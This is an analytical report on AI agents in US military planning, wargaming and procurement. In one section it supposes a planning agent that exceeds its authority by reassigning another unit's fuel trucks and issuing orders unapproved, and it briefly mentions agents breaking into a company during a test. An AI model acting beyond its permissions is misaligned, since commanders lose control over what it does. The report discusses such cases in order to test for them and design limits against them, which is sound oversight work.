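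Their remedy comes from the artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim agree. Several separately developed AI systems would work on the same problem. If they agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander; otherwise, a person would find out why they differed.

Having two AI systems check each plan would catch many ordinary mistakes, provided that the systems are independent. Suppose each system overlooks a weak bridge in 20 of 100 plans. If their errors are unrelated, both will overlook it in only about four. If they learned from the same documents and always make the same mistakes, both will overlook it in all 20, and their agreement will make the staff more confident in a bad plan. Different companies' models share much of their training text, so an army would have to measure how often they fail together.

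The remedy works much less well for brilliant and baffling advice, which is Hill and Blair's main subject. If one system proposes a march like Grant's and the others propose something conventional, a person has to judge the unusual plan. But by Hill and Blair's own argument, that person cannot understand it. The check would therefore tend to favor ideas that several machines share over original ones. Gunners can also test their aim by seeing where a shell lands and then correct the next shot, but a commander may have only one attempt at a campaign.

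Hill and Blair's best point is that commanders already rely on judgments they cannot follow. Sherman knew and trusted Grant, so he did not need Grant to convince him. Demanding a full explanation from a machine sets a higher standard than armies set for generals. But Sherman knew Grant's record in war, and a language model has no comparable record. Its developer may also replace it within months with one that behaves differently. An army could build such a record in exercises, but would have to start again, at least partly, with every major update.

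### The mission command objection

Wilcox and Metcalf object to both proposals on the grounds of mission command, the U.S. Army's approach to command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates free to decide how to achieve it. The approach depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the situation and disciplined initiative. Army doctrine separates the art of command, which includes judgment and leadership, from the science of control, which covers procedures and information systems. Wilcox and Metcalf would let AI help with control but not take over command. They fear that agents will work too fast for commanders to follow and will carry out tasks that do not match the commander's intent.

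The paper opens with an invented scene at a corps headquarters. A system called ARGUS, which has been right for a week, identifies a hostile drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7% confidence. Jamming has cut off the unit that could confirm it. Another system has already drafted the strike orders, and the officer on duty has 60 seconds to approve them. The scene is not evidence about real systems, but it shows how a design can turn a centaur (a human directing a machine) into a minotaur (a machine directing a human) while leaving a human in charge on paper. The countdown and the finished orders are design choices, and an army could leave them out.

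The objection is strongest when a plan starts to go wrong. A machine might send the brigade's tanks over the hill road without anyone knowing why, and rain might then close the road. A battalion commander who knew the move was meant to keep the highway clear for the bridging trucks could find another way to do that, but one who knew only the route would have to stop and ask for new orders, perhaps over a jammed radio. Subordinates need the reason for a plan so that they can change it sensibly, and Hill and Blair's cross-checks would not supply it. Grant knew why he had left his supply lines, so he could adjust when something changed.

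Jensen and Strohmeyer reasonably reply that large staffs already damage mission command, because big headquarters try to control both the planning and the execution of operations, which leaves the units below less freedom. A smaller staff might interfere less. Mission command also requires commanders to delegate to people without following their every step, so the objection to agents cannot be delegation alone.

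Whether a smaller staff would interfere less with subordinate units depends on what the agents produce. COA-GPT gave each of 16 units its own command, with coordinates or a target. A division with a faster version could send detailed orders to every company several times a day, and a nervous commander would be tempted to do so. An army that wants to keep mission command could instead have the software draft a purpose, limits and resources for each subordinate unit, and leave the method to the unit.

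Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence does not settle how to divide the work, because the officers in their games used a single tool, mostly by typing questions, and the games did not test a staff built around agents. Wilcox and Metcalf also treat the line between art and science as clearer than it is. For example, setting the weights for speed and safety in a table of plans is partly a calculation and partly a judgment about which risks are worth taking.

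The three sides agree more than their language suggests. Jensen and Strohmeyer leave decisions to people, Hill and Blair bring a person in when machines disagree, and Wilcox and Metcalf accept machine help with control. They differ over whether staff officers have to work through a problem themselves to understand it, and how many officers an army must keep who can still do so. A staff college could test the first question by giving one group an agent's finished plan, having another write its own, and comparing how well each adapts when the situation changes.

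### Agents that exceed their authority

Jensen and Strohmeyer share one concern with their critics, which is whether a model follows human intent. They expect this question to become more pressing as models improve, and to bring new calls for mission command.

An agent can depart from a commander's intent by exceeding its authority, even if its plan is good. Suppose an agent has permission to draft the brigade's movement order and finds that one convoy will run out of fuel. It reassigns another battalion's fuel trucks and sends the order itself. The new plan may be better, but the other battalion has lost its fuel without a commander deciding that it should. Hill and Blair's cross-check might miss this, because three systems could agree on the recommended plan after one of them had already acted on it.

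Neither Jensen and Strohmeyer nor Wilcox and Metcalf report a real case of a planning agent doing this, so the example shows a risk but not how common it is. An army could test for this in an exercise by giving an agent a task it can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and recording what the agent does.

Fixed software limits offer better protection than an instruction in the prompt. The planning agent could read the road survey, run the route planner and write drafts, but it would have no access to the system that sends orders or assigns trucks. An officer would have to release each order, and a separate record would show what the agent had tried to do. Scale AI defines agents as acting under "human intent and oversight", and these limits would enforce part of that definition. But reviewing each order takes time. If the agent produces 40 changes an hour, the officer has 90 seconds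 for each and may soon approve them without reading them.

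## Can a language model play the enemy or umpire the game?

A language model can play an opponent that makes plausible moves, and it can draft an umpire's rulings within minutes. Nobody has shown that it behaves as a real enemy would, and it can give different rulings on the same move. Most published tests of model players simulate nuclear crises with no human players. The staff colleges have used models as umpires in lessons without measuring how good the rulings were.

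An enemy player may be erratic, since real commanders sometimes are, but an umpire has to be consistent. A team that loses a battalion on one ruling will want to know that another team would have lost it in the same situation.

### Model players and human experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play simplified conflicts by choosing moves from a menu. Several of the models tended to escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later told Politico (as reprinted by Futurism), "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that nobody really knew why.

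Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

The researchers sometimes had a model write out a discussion among team members and sometimes had it simply state what the team would do. This choice also affected how many actions the model took and how aggressive they were. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. Describing the players' backgrounds and preferences to the model did not produce the differences that such people would show. This is a serious defect in an enemy player, because a staff may want to face a cautious admiral one day and a reckless one the next, and these models could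 not reliably play either.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the best-known test of newer models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

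On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, without numbers or ranks. Occasionally, the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

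| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The column for all-out war overstates how often the models chose it. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a lower, though still extreme, level and the accident rule raised it. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

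GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the 19th and last, while Gemini was predicting a conventional mobilisation. A staff that had practised against it only without deadlines would have underestimated how likely it was to use nuclear weapons. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

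Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model took any of them in roughly 650 choices, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of cases.

The rates of nuclear use in Payne's game were, as he says, remarkably high by historical standards. But no people played the game, and human players do things in games that leaders have never done in office. The 2024 comparison with experts is therefore better evidence of how models and people differ, although it used older models. The scenario also gave one of Payne's two states a leader inclined to take risks, so some of what he describes as a model's personality may come from the role it was given.

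### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows what causes AI escalation. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They ran three versions of their own simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute.

In the first version, the model players set their own aims, and there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found ways to avoid war. In the third, the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

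League and Dawson suggest that the aims written into a game may cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training text, which they say contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises calm down.

League and Dawson say they had too few runs of each version to settle the question. Their players also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's picked from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, covering all four combinations of free or listed moves and aims chosen by the player or set by the game. If escalation follows the aims whether moves are free or listed, the aims are fairly clearly the cause. Adding some human teams would improve the design further, because officers told to settle a border dispute on their own terms might also resort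 to nuclear weapons, in which case the model would be playing the game as written.

An exercise planner who uses a model as the enemy can fix the escalation by rewriting a paragraph of Red's instructions if the aims cause it. If the training text causes it, the planner needs a different model or has to correct for the model's tendency to escalate.

League and Dawson also found a different fault. In a set of Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently repeating history. An enemy like this would follow the published doctrine on the river line however the brigade had deployed, so a staff would learn little from beating it.

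### Whose enemy is it?

In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a Maryland research centre that works for the Pentagon, distinguishes how well a model can replicate an adversary from the easier question of how well it can replicate Americans pretending to be that adversary. Human enemy teams in American war games are made up of Americans doing just that.

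Researchers can test whether a model plays like an officer by giving both the same position and comparing their moves. It is harder to test whether a model plays like the adversary's commanders, because researchers would need records of how those commanders decide, and none exist for a war that has not happened.

Many exercises need only a capable opponent, which is easier to provide than one that behaves like the real enemy. A brigade staff testing its river defence wants an opponent who finds the gap between two battalions, even if the real enemy commander might have missed it. But when a theater army asks whether strikes on ports would lead to nuclear use, the answer is useful only if the model's choices resemble the real enemy's. The evidence from the crisis games does not support using a model that way.

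James Moorhouse, who designs war games in Australia, writes in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) that players want to know why Red, the enemy side, made a move, and that a team that cannot show its reasoning soon loses them. A model playing Red will always give a reason when asked, but League and Dawson warn that the reasoning a model reports may be false, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how it chose the move.

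### Pacific Strategy: a model among the umpires

In Pacific Strategy, the U.S. Army War College exercise about an invasion of Taiwan, the faculty kept the final say and used a model for much of the writing. After each team briefed its plan, the umpires met to discuss the main results. They uploaded both written plans to the model, which already had the scenario book, each team's secret instructions and the course readings. They told it to prioritize this material over the internet. One instructor briefed the main results immediately, and the teams had a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later.

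In this first trial, the faculty gave the model no criteria for recommending an outcome. It generated three: how a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how it handled allies, and how well it combined land, sea, air and other forces. These criteria would be reasonable for grading an essay on strategy, but they don't cover whether the landing ships could cross the strait.

When the moves led to a large battle, the faculty decided the result and the model generated the loss figures. In one report, China's southern landing lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades, while a northern landing held a port with a brigade at about 40% of its strength. Spahr and colleagues mention only that the model cross-referenced the list of forces in the handbook, and they describe no calculation behind the 40% figure. They credit the model with a "discrete event simulation capability" for writing a timeline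 of six months of crisis, but describe no simulator.

The arrangement suited teaching. Instructors removed invented details and deliberately changed some outcomes, for example to make students spend resources on rescuing a disabled ship. Changing outcomes this way would be unacceptable in a game meant to test a real plan, so the faculty's satisfaction is weak evidence that the arrangement would work for that purpose.

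### A medical officer and a machine corps

The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College went further and used a model to stand in for a whole headquarters. Thad Weist, the instructor who had tested different umpire prompts, describes the exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and planned a river crossing. The corps headquarters above them consisted of one medical service officer with little experience of targeting or reconnaissance and a model on the Army's Vantage platform.

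The faculty loaded the model with doctrine, the corps order, the division's briefing slides and its plan for gathering intelligence. The model then generated daily updates for all three divisions in the corps, damage reports for the students' strikes and new complications. When the faculty had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the model generated two new questions for the students to investigate about the gap opening between the units. Another day it added a mass migration and unrest in the division's rear area to the scenario.

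This use is convincing because a division can rarely borrow a real corps headquarters for practice, and the alternative was a single officer guessing about matters outside his field.

Weist's evidence that the products were good is much weaker. He reports that intelligence and executive summaries grew from three pages at most to an average of 20, but a busy staff might consider that a defect. He says the most significant discovery was that, by the third day, the model was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. But the model was writing the reports about the enemy and had been fed its own earlier summaries, so its forecast was a continuation of its own story.

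The article ends by warning strongly about voluminous but shallow products and staff officers who accept them without question. Weist does not mention any targeting expert checking the damage reports, an obvious safeguard given who was running the corps.

### The same umpire, asked twice

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured how consistent a model's rulings are, which none of these exercises did. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident, kept the dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire.

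In this exercise, a player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The umpire sets a target, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus a modifier, reaches it. Suppose a player claims 60% and rolls a 10. Under the rulebook, the target is (100 − 60) ÷ 5 + 1 = 9. The player had more arguments for the action than against it, which adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target for the same action, it set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

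Epstein then had two models rule on the same actions again.

| Who sets the target | Claude Opus 5: own results changed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: own results changed |
|---|---|---|
| The rulebook alone | 0% | 0% |
| The model, adjusting the rulebook's figure | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

With 42 actions per game, a second run by the same free umpire would change about six results, compared with one to three when the umpire starts from the rules. Switching to the other company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the results than repeating the run with the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. Exercise planners should worry less about which model to buy than about what it is given to start from.

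A panel of four models, ruling by the median, reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight, so counting successes would not reveal these reversals. Disagreement within the panel did not help identify them either, since the rulings on which the models were furthest apart were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's. The models also had the option to report uncertainty, but none did so in 1,511 rulings.

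Epstein does not claim that any of these rulings is right, because his test has no correct answers or human umpires' rulings to compare them with. The rulebook also starts from the player's claim, so a boastful player who says 90% gets a target of 3. When Gemini was allowed to adjust the rulebook's target, it left it unchanged in 93% of rulings. A planner who copies this method should take the starting figure from a table of ranges and losses, as the Prussian umpires did.

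The War College's umpires gave their model no criteria, so their first trial was close to the free method. They could run each pair of plans through the model three times before reading any of the answers. If the northern landing succeeded in two runs and failed in the third, the faculty would know that they had to decide the outcome themselves.

### Letting a simulation decide

The alternative is to use the language model only as an interface to a simulation. An officer gives orders in plain English, the model turns them into inputs for the simulation, the simulation calculates what happens, and the model reports the result in words.

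GenWar Sim, a tool from APL's Generative Wargaming Lab, runs on top of the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, a military simulation program. In the laboratory's demonstration, a blue team has to pick five assets for a mission. The team asks the language model for options and confirms its orders, then the simulation calculates the outcome and returns it to the chat. According to AFCEA, this takes about a minute, compared with months for a traditional modelling study.

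The laboratory's Kelly Diaz says the long studies and the quick tool do different work. The studies are far more detailed, while the tool is meant to give people in a war game a better basis for debate. Mather thinks the main benefit is that a player who dislikes a result can rewind and try something else. AFCEA reports users' enthusiasm and caution but no test of how often the model translates an order correctly.

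The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates an order. If an officer orders a destroyer to wait until the enemy's radar is down, and the model leaves out that condition, the simulation will accurately simulate an order he didn't give. The officer needs to see the translated order, in a form he can read, before it runs.

A bigger difficulty is that simulations need details that commanders don't give. The Naval War College found this in Global 21, its largest war game, which had more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes how a simulation of finding and tracking ships needed exact courses, speeds and salvo sizes, while the game was about decisions several levels higher. So the College had a few players act as watch officers and make the small decisions minute by minute. Analysts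 then had to separate those decisions from the commanders' own.

A language model could fill in such details much faster. But it would then be choosing each ship's tactics instead of umpiring, and a commander might lose a battle because of a formation the model picked. The game's designers would need to keep a record of who decided what, as the Naval War College's analysts did.

Compton and colleagues also warn that a game can end up designed around its simulation, with turns as long as the software needs and orders in the form it accepts. An article in War on the Rocks objects more generally that most war games do not need more precise results. Whether a carrier survives a missile salvo may matter less than what the players do next. This is right for a game about alliance politics, but a staff that wants to know whether its fuel will last does need more precise results.

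The Air Force's own system, WarMatrix, combines data, simulations and AI. It was first used operationally in a two-week war game in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 150 participants, including allied representatives, played six 24-hour moves. Physics-based models informed the rulings, and the system recorded decisions and the evidence for them so that analysts could trace a result afterwards.

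The Air Force says that AI speeds up the analysis in WarMatrix, but it has not said whether a language model translates the players' orders, as one does in GenWar Sim. It has published no figures on speed or errors. The service called the game an initial test of the concept. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists an $80 million agreement for the system, which suggests that the service was confident enough to continue.

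### A thousand games without people

When models play both sides and software decides the results, a war game can run without human players or umpires. Moorhouse considers this the biggest gain. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), he writes that a human game usually gets one or two runs with one group of players, whereas a team can now run a scenario thousands of times before anyone sits down to play, varying the starting conditions, the enemy's actions and the dice rolls.

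Suppose the model playing Red attacks across the river in 700 of 1,000 runs. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about three percentage points, compared with 20 points for 20 runs. But that margin applies only to how often this model attacks when given these instructions. A real commander might attack three times in ten, and another million runs would not bring the estimate any closer to that rate. League and Dawson compare repeating the runs to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

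One model's tendencies can also leave out whole possibilities. Payne's models never made a concession. A staff that used them for a thousand runs to prepare for a crisis would probably never see the enemy offer one, and might have no plan for accepting a concession in the real crisis.

Machine-only runs are more useful for comparisons. If Red attacks in 70% of runs when the bridging trucks are at the rear of the column and in 40% when they are at the front, the staff has a reason to look at the trucks, even if both figures are wrong. The difference could still be a quirk of the model, so the staff should repeat the runs with a model from another company. Repeated runs can also expose mistakes in the game, such as a rule that lets a convoy cross a destroyed bridge.

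Panda and Reddie think games played only by models provide data about models rather than people. League and Dawson agree, but think such data will be worth having because governments will increasingly take advice from these systems. Both points are reasons not to treat a thousand runs of such a game as a forecast of what people will do.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) doubts that a language model should be a player in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions achieve and an umpire weighs the arguments. She argues that professional designers run these games to study how people decide, and that people bring grudges, preferences and bad memories to their decisions. A model has been trained on far more text than any official has read, and it has no stake in surviving. Cohen also asks why anyone would trust a model to keep a game's secrets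 after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Software can partly address the worry about secrets by withholding the other side's plans from each model player. Her main argument is stronger, and the 2024 comparison supports it, because the models it tested could not take on the backgrounds and preferences of different players. But she goes too far in doubting that a model will ever run a matrix game as an expert does. Researchers can test whether newer models have the same failing, and her argument about players does not apply to a model that takes notes or drafts rulings.

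Moorhouse makes modest claims for his thousands of runs. He calls the machine enemy "decent (not perfect)" and says it creates new work, such as checking far more output and choosing which of a thousand runs deserve a senior officer's time. He writes that when a senior player disputes a drafted ruling in front of everyone, someone with the standing to do so must make the decision and defend it.

He and Cohen could both accept a game that machines play first, with people then playing the decisive part. If the outcome of the thousand runs is repeatedly decided in the hour when the bridge goes down, the organisers can start the human game at that hour, with officers on both sides.

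## Who builds these tools, and on what terms?

Private companies build most of the AI tools that American planning staffs use, often around another company's language model. The contracts determine whether anyone fixes the faults that officers find, who may reuse the fixes, and what happens if a supplier and the government have a dispute. For the Army War College's 2025 war games, the contract covered using Donovan but not fixing it.

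### Where a fault report stops

The Pentagon paid for Donovan through GIDE, a series of experiments for which it bought licences from several vendors. According to Wilcox and Pfaff, the government could not fund further development through GIDE, so the faults that the College's war-gamers found in May 2025 stayed in the software.

If a planner in that game asks Donovan when the last vehicle in a column will arrive and the answer is off by 40 minutes, somebody has to notice the error and write down the question, the documents the model had and the correct time. A busy officer may just fix the table and carry on. The game was secret, so the record stays on a classified network until an official clears it for release or the vendor finds an engineer with the right clearance.

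The engineer then looks for the cause. Donovan is an application built around a model, so the error could come from its document search, from Scale AI's instructions to the model, or from the model itself, which another company controls. If the error is in a movement time, the likely fix is to connect Donovan to a calculator. Someone has to pay for that work, security officials have to approve the new version for the classified network, and officers have to retest it with the same question.

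The War College published its findings in August 2025, so Scale AI's engineers could read in general terms what was wrong, but the officers had no means of getting the findings acted on. GIDE had no money for the repair. Scale AI could have paid for it, and Wilcox and Pfaff do not say whether anyone asked. They do report that vendors at a Pentagon conference that September complained of how hard it was to get valid feedback from operational users.

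Wilcox and Pfaff write that units such as the XVIII Airborne Corps are left to experiment with inadequate systems and publish the results, hoping to attract a vendor with a better one. This is a slow way to get better software, and an enemy can learn from the published results what the current software gets wrong.

### Four ways to pay for the repair

The College's Center for Strategic Leadership has been looking for other funding. Wilcox and Pfaff name cooperative research agreements, small-business research awards and existing Army contracts, and they praise an Army programme called FUZE. The Pentagon also heavily uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most standard purchasing rules.

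| Route | What it pays for | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, as with Donovan | Use of the existing product | The licensed users, for as long as the licence lasts |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Joint research. The government side gives staff, facilities and equipment but no money, while the company may give both | The company can usually keep or license the inventions, and the government keeps a free licence to use them |
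| Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) | A feasibility study, then a prototype, from a company with no more than 500 employees | The company owns its work. The government may use it but generally cannot pass the protected data or code to a competitor for 20 years |
| Other transaction agreement | Research or a prototype, and production if a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive | Whoever the two sides agree on, since they negotiate the rights |
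| FUZE | Faster adoption of new technology, through existing sources such as prize competitions and small-business awards | Depends on which source makes the award |

Each of these routes has a drawback for the Donovan problem. Under a CRADA, the College could lend Scale AI its officers, scenarios and logs, but the company would have to pay its own engineers. Small-business awards would pay for engineers, but Scale AI is too large to qualify. A small firm could build a movement calculator with such an award, but Scale AI would then have to let Donovan use it. An other transaction agreement could pay Scale AI directly, but a war college would need a budget for it and a purchasing office willing to write it.

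The simplest remedy may be a clause in the original contract. The government could set aside part of the price for repairing faults found in named exercises. Each repair would have a deadline, and the officers who found the fault would retest the tool. The vendor would probably charge more, since it cannot know in advance how many faults there will be.

### Four arrangements compared

American planning tools come out of several different arrangements, and a fault takes a different path in each.

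| Arrangement | Who can repair a fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product adapted for the military (Donovan, Thunderforge) | The vendor, if someone pays | Military needs compete with those of other customers |
| Laboratory testbed with a small partner (COA-GPT) | The researchers and their partner | A good prototype may never reach ordinary units |
| Purpose-built system (WarMatrix) | The contractor, within the agreement | High cost and reliance on one builder |
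| Tools that officers build on shared platforms (Vantage, GenAI.mil) | The officers who built them | The builders move to other posts |

Thunderforge is the largest known attempt to adapt a commercial product for theater planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025 but did not disclose its value (DefenseScoop, 2025). Anduril supplies its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft supplies language-model technology. The users are the American joint commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The system is meant to help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theater and assess strategy (Defense One, 2025).

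By autumn 2026, Scale AI was advertising results. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary published on 6 October, says Thunderforge is deployed in both commands and its agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. It also reports a test by an unnamed defence research organisation, in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. An advertisement on Defense One's website, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, presents this as a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time".

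These are different claims, because mission analysis is one of seven steps in the Army's planning process. If mission analysis took eight of the river brigade's 24 hours, finishing it 36% sooner would save just under three hours, or 12% of the total. A test with control groups is still better evidence than most vendors offer, but neither account names the organisation or gives the number of teams, the task or how graders judged quality. It is also unclear from either account whether Thunderforge has moved beyond the prototype contract.

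Soldiers' feedback reaches the engineers of COA-GPT much more directly. The Army Research Laboratory runs regular experiments with soldiers and uses their comments to change the testbed. Its researchers can replace a faulty component themselves, and they work directly with Hyssos Tech, the small company that makes the map interface. If officers at Fort Irwin complained that the software misread a boundary as a route, the people who could fix it were already part of the experiment.

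The laboratory's job is research, though, and it plans to keep refining the tool and studying how staffs work. It has not said which unit will receive COA-GPT or when. A testbed can therefore improve for years without helping a brigade with its routine work.

**WarMatrix**, the Air Force's war-gaming system, has received far more money. On 14 August 2026 Code Metal (2026), a software company that specialises in translating code and proving the translation correct, announced an $80 million other transaction agreement. The agreement funds AI that coordinates established simulations, including the one GenWar Sim is built on. Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* reports that the company promises courses of action in hours instead of months, for uses that include operational planning, education and force design. The announcement came less than five months after the system's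 first operational war game.

Public accounts differ on who built WarMatrix. Code Metal says it built the system in partnership with the Air Force, while ExecutiveGov describes it as developed by the Department of the Air Force. If the government owns the code, it can hire another company to repair or extend it, but if Code Metal owns important parts, the Air Force will have to keep going back to Code Metal for that work, which could become expensive. The agreement presumably settles who owns the code, but its terms on ownership are not public.

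### Tools that officers build themselves

Officers can also build small tools on platforms the armed forces already have. Two of these are Vantage, the Army's data platform, which runs on Palantir's software, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for using approved commercial models. Fort Leavenworth's war-gaming agent, for example, was built on Vantage.

The choice of models has changed quickly. In *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (March 2025), Pharathikoune recommended two earlier government chat tools to soldiers, NIPRGPT for comparing courses of action and CamoGPT for jobs such as planning supply convoy routes. He also insisted that an expert check every answer.

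The soldiers who write Army doctrine at Fort Leavenworth began with CamoGPT and have since moved to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, uses the models to compare 20 or 30 reports at a time and uses Vantage to look up data from exercises. The fabrication he sees most often is a nonexistent source, such as a 1994 article by a "Colonel Jones". His checking also matters for planning tools, which retrieve passages from doctrine and could present an invented example as authoritative if it reached print.

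U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, took this approach furthest during the 2026 war with Iran. It put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor and told operators to bring them problems. The engineers had 24 hours to produce a first working version, which they then improved using the operators' comments. The command's chief data and AI officer described the results in a DefenseScoop interview, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that the command built about 33 apps in the first two weeks and that roughly half were still in use months later.

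One app read diplomatic cables and picked out those that affected access to bases or airspace. Another summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that the official said used to occupy four or five people for hours. All the figures come from this one official, and nobody outside the command has checked them or reported how often the summaries were wrong.

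Even so, the arrangement removed most of the obstacles that stopped the Donovan report. The engineer sat beside the operator, worked with the same data and did not need a new contract for each change. Dropping half the apps is also a reasonable result, because little is lost when a tool fails after two days. The command still depended on Palantir, because every app ran inside the company's Maven Smart System.

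GenAI.mil offers less freedom, at least to some users. An official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that it did not connect to other software and that they could not build agents on it. The official also said that work that took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription took four hours on government systems. But a photograph in the article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026. Access may vary between users, or the official may have meant agents that work across several programs.

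Another official in the same article refuses to see any staff product that has not been through AI at least once. The rule will teach people to use the tools, but it will also raise usage figures whether or not the staff products improve, so those figures would be poor evidence for buying more of the software.

Tools built by officers are hard to maintain because their builders move on. A student leaves Fort Leavenworth after a year, and a staff officer usually changes posts within two or three. If the Army replaces a vehicle after the builder of a fuel calculator has left, the calculator may keep using the old vehicle's fuel consumption.

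### What vendors want and what units want

Vendors earn the most by selling one product to many customers. Scale AI's *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* advertises agents for war gaming and courses of action, as well as for personnel management, fraud investigations, legal work and budgets. Wilcox and Pfaff complain that the incentive to sell widely leaves the military with the same models that teenagers use for school reports.

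The complaint is only partly right. Companies can afford to train very capable models because millions of people pay for them, and no army could fund a comparable model for its planners alone. Wilcox and Pfaff accept that civilian software is often the most economical choice. Some of Donovan's faults, such as its arithmetic errors, would also matter to accountants and delivery firms, so vendors have a commercial reason to fix them.

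Commercial developers have little incentive to fix problems that only soldiers have. Few delivery firms care about phase lines or about two columns sharing a bridge. A sensible military buyer would leave general improvements to the market and spend its development money on these specialized problems. To do that, it has to know which faults the market is likely to fix. Wilcox and Pfaff are most persuasive on this point, arguing that the people who buy the software should understand the task well enough to specify what the tool must do.

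Secrecy makes this harder, because the best test data comes from real plans that most developers are not allowed to see. Officers can partly work around this by writing an unclassified version of a question the tool got wrong. The 40-minute error does not depend on a secret port or a particular brigade, so it would probably also appear with an invented road and 200 invented vehicles, and any engineer could work on it. The method is less useful when the answer depends on secret facts, such as how many missiles of a given type are in stock.

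### Scale AI's plan and the War College's

Scale AI's policy paper proposes testing the tools by comparing staffs with and without them. It also proposes a small office within the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's AI office to set common standards for scenarios, data and records of what the models did. A shared "commons" would provide approved models, a library of scenarios and machine-readable after-action reports on both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon's testing officials would set the standards for a limited set of staff tasks, and senior leaders would track whether the findings change doctrine, training and purchases.

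The commons meets a real need. If the War College's 2025 games had used a shared record format, another school could have put the same questions to a newer model in 2026 and might have learned whether the faults persist.

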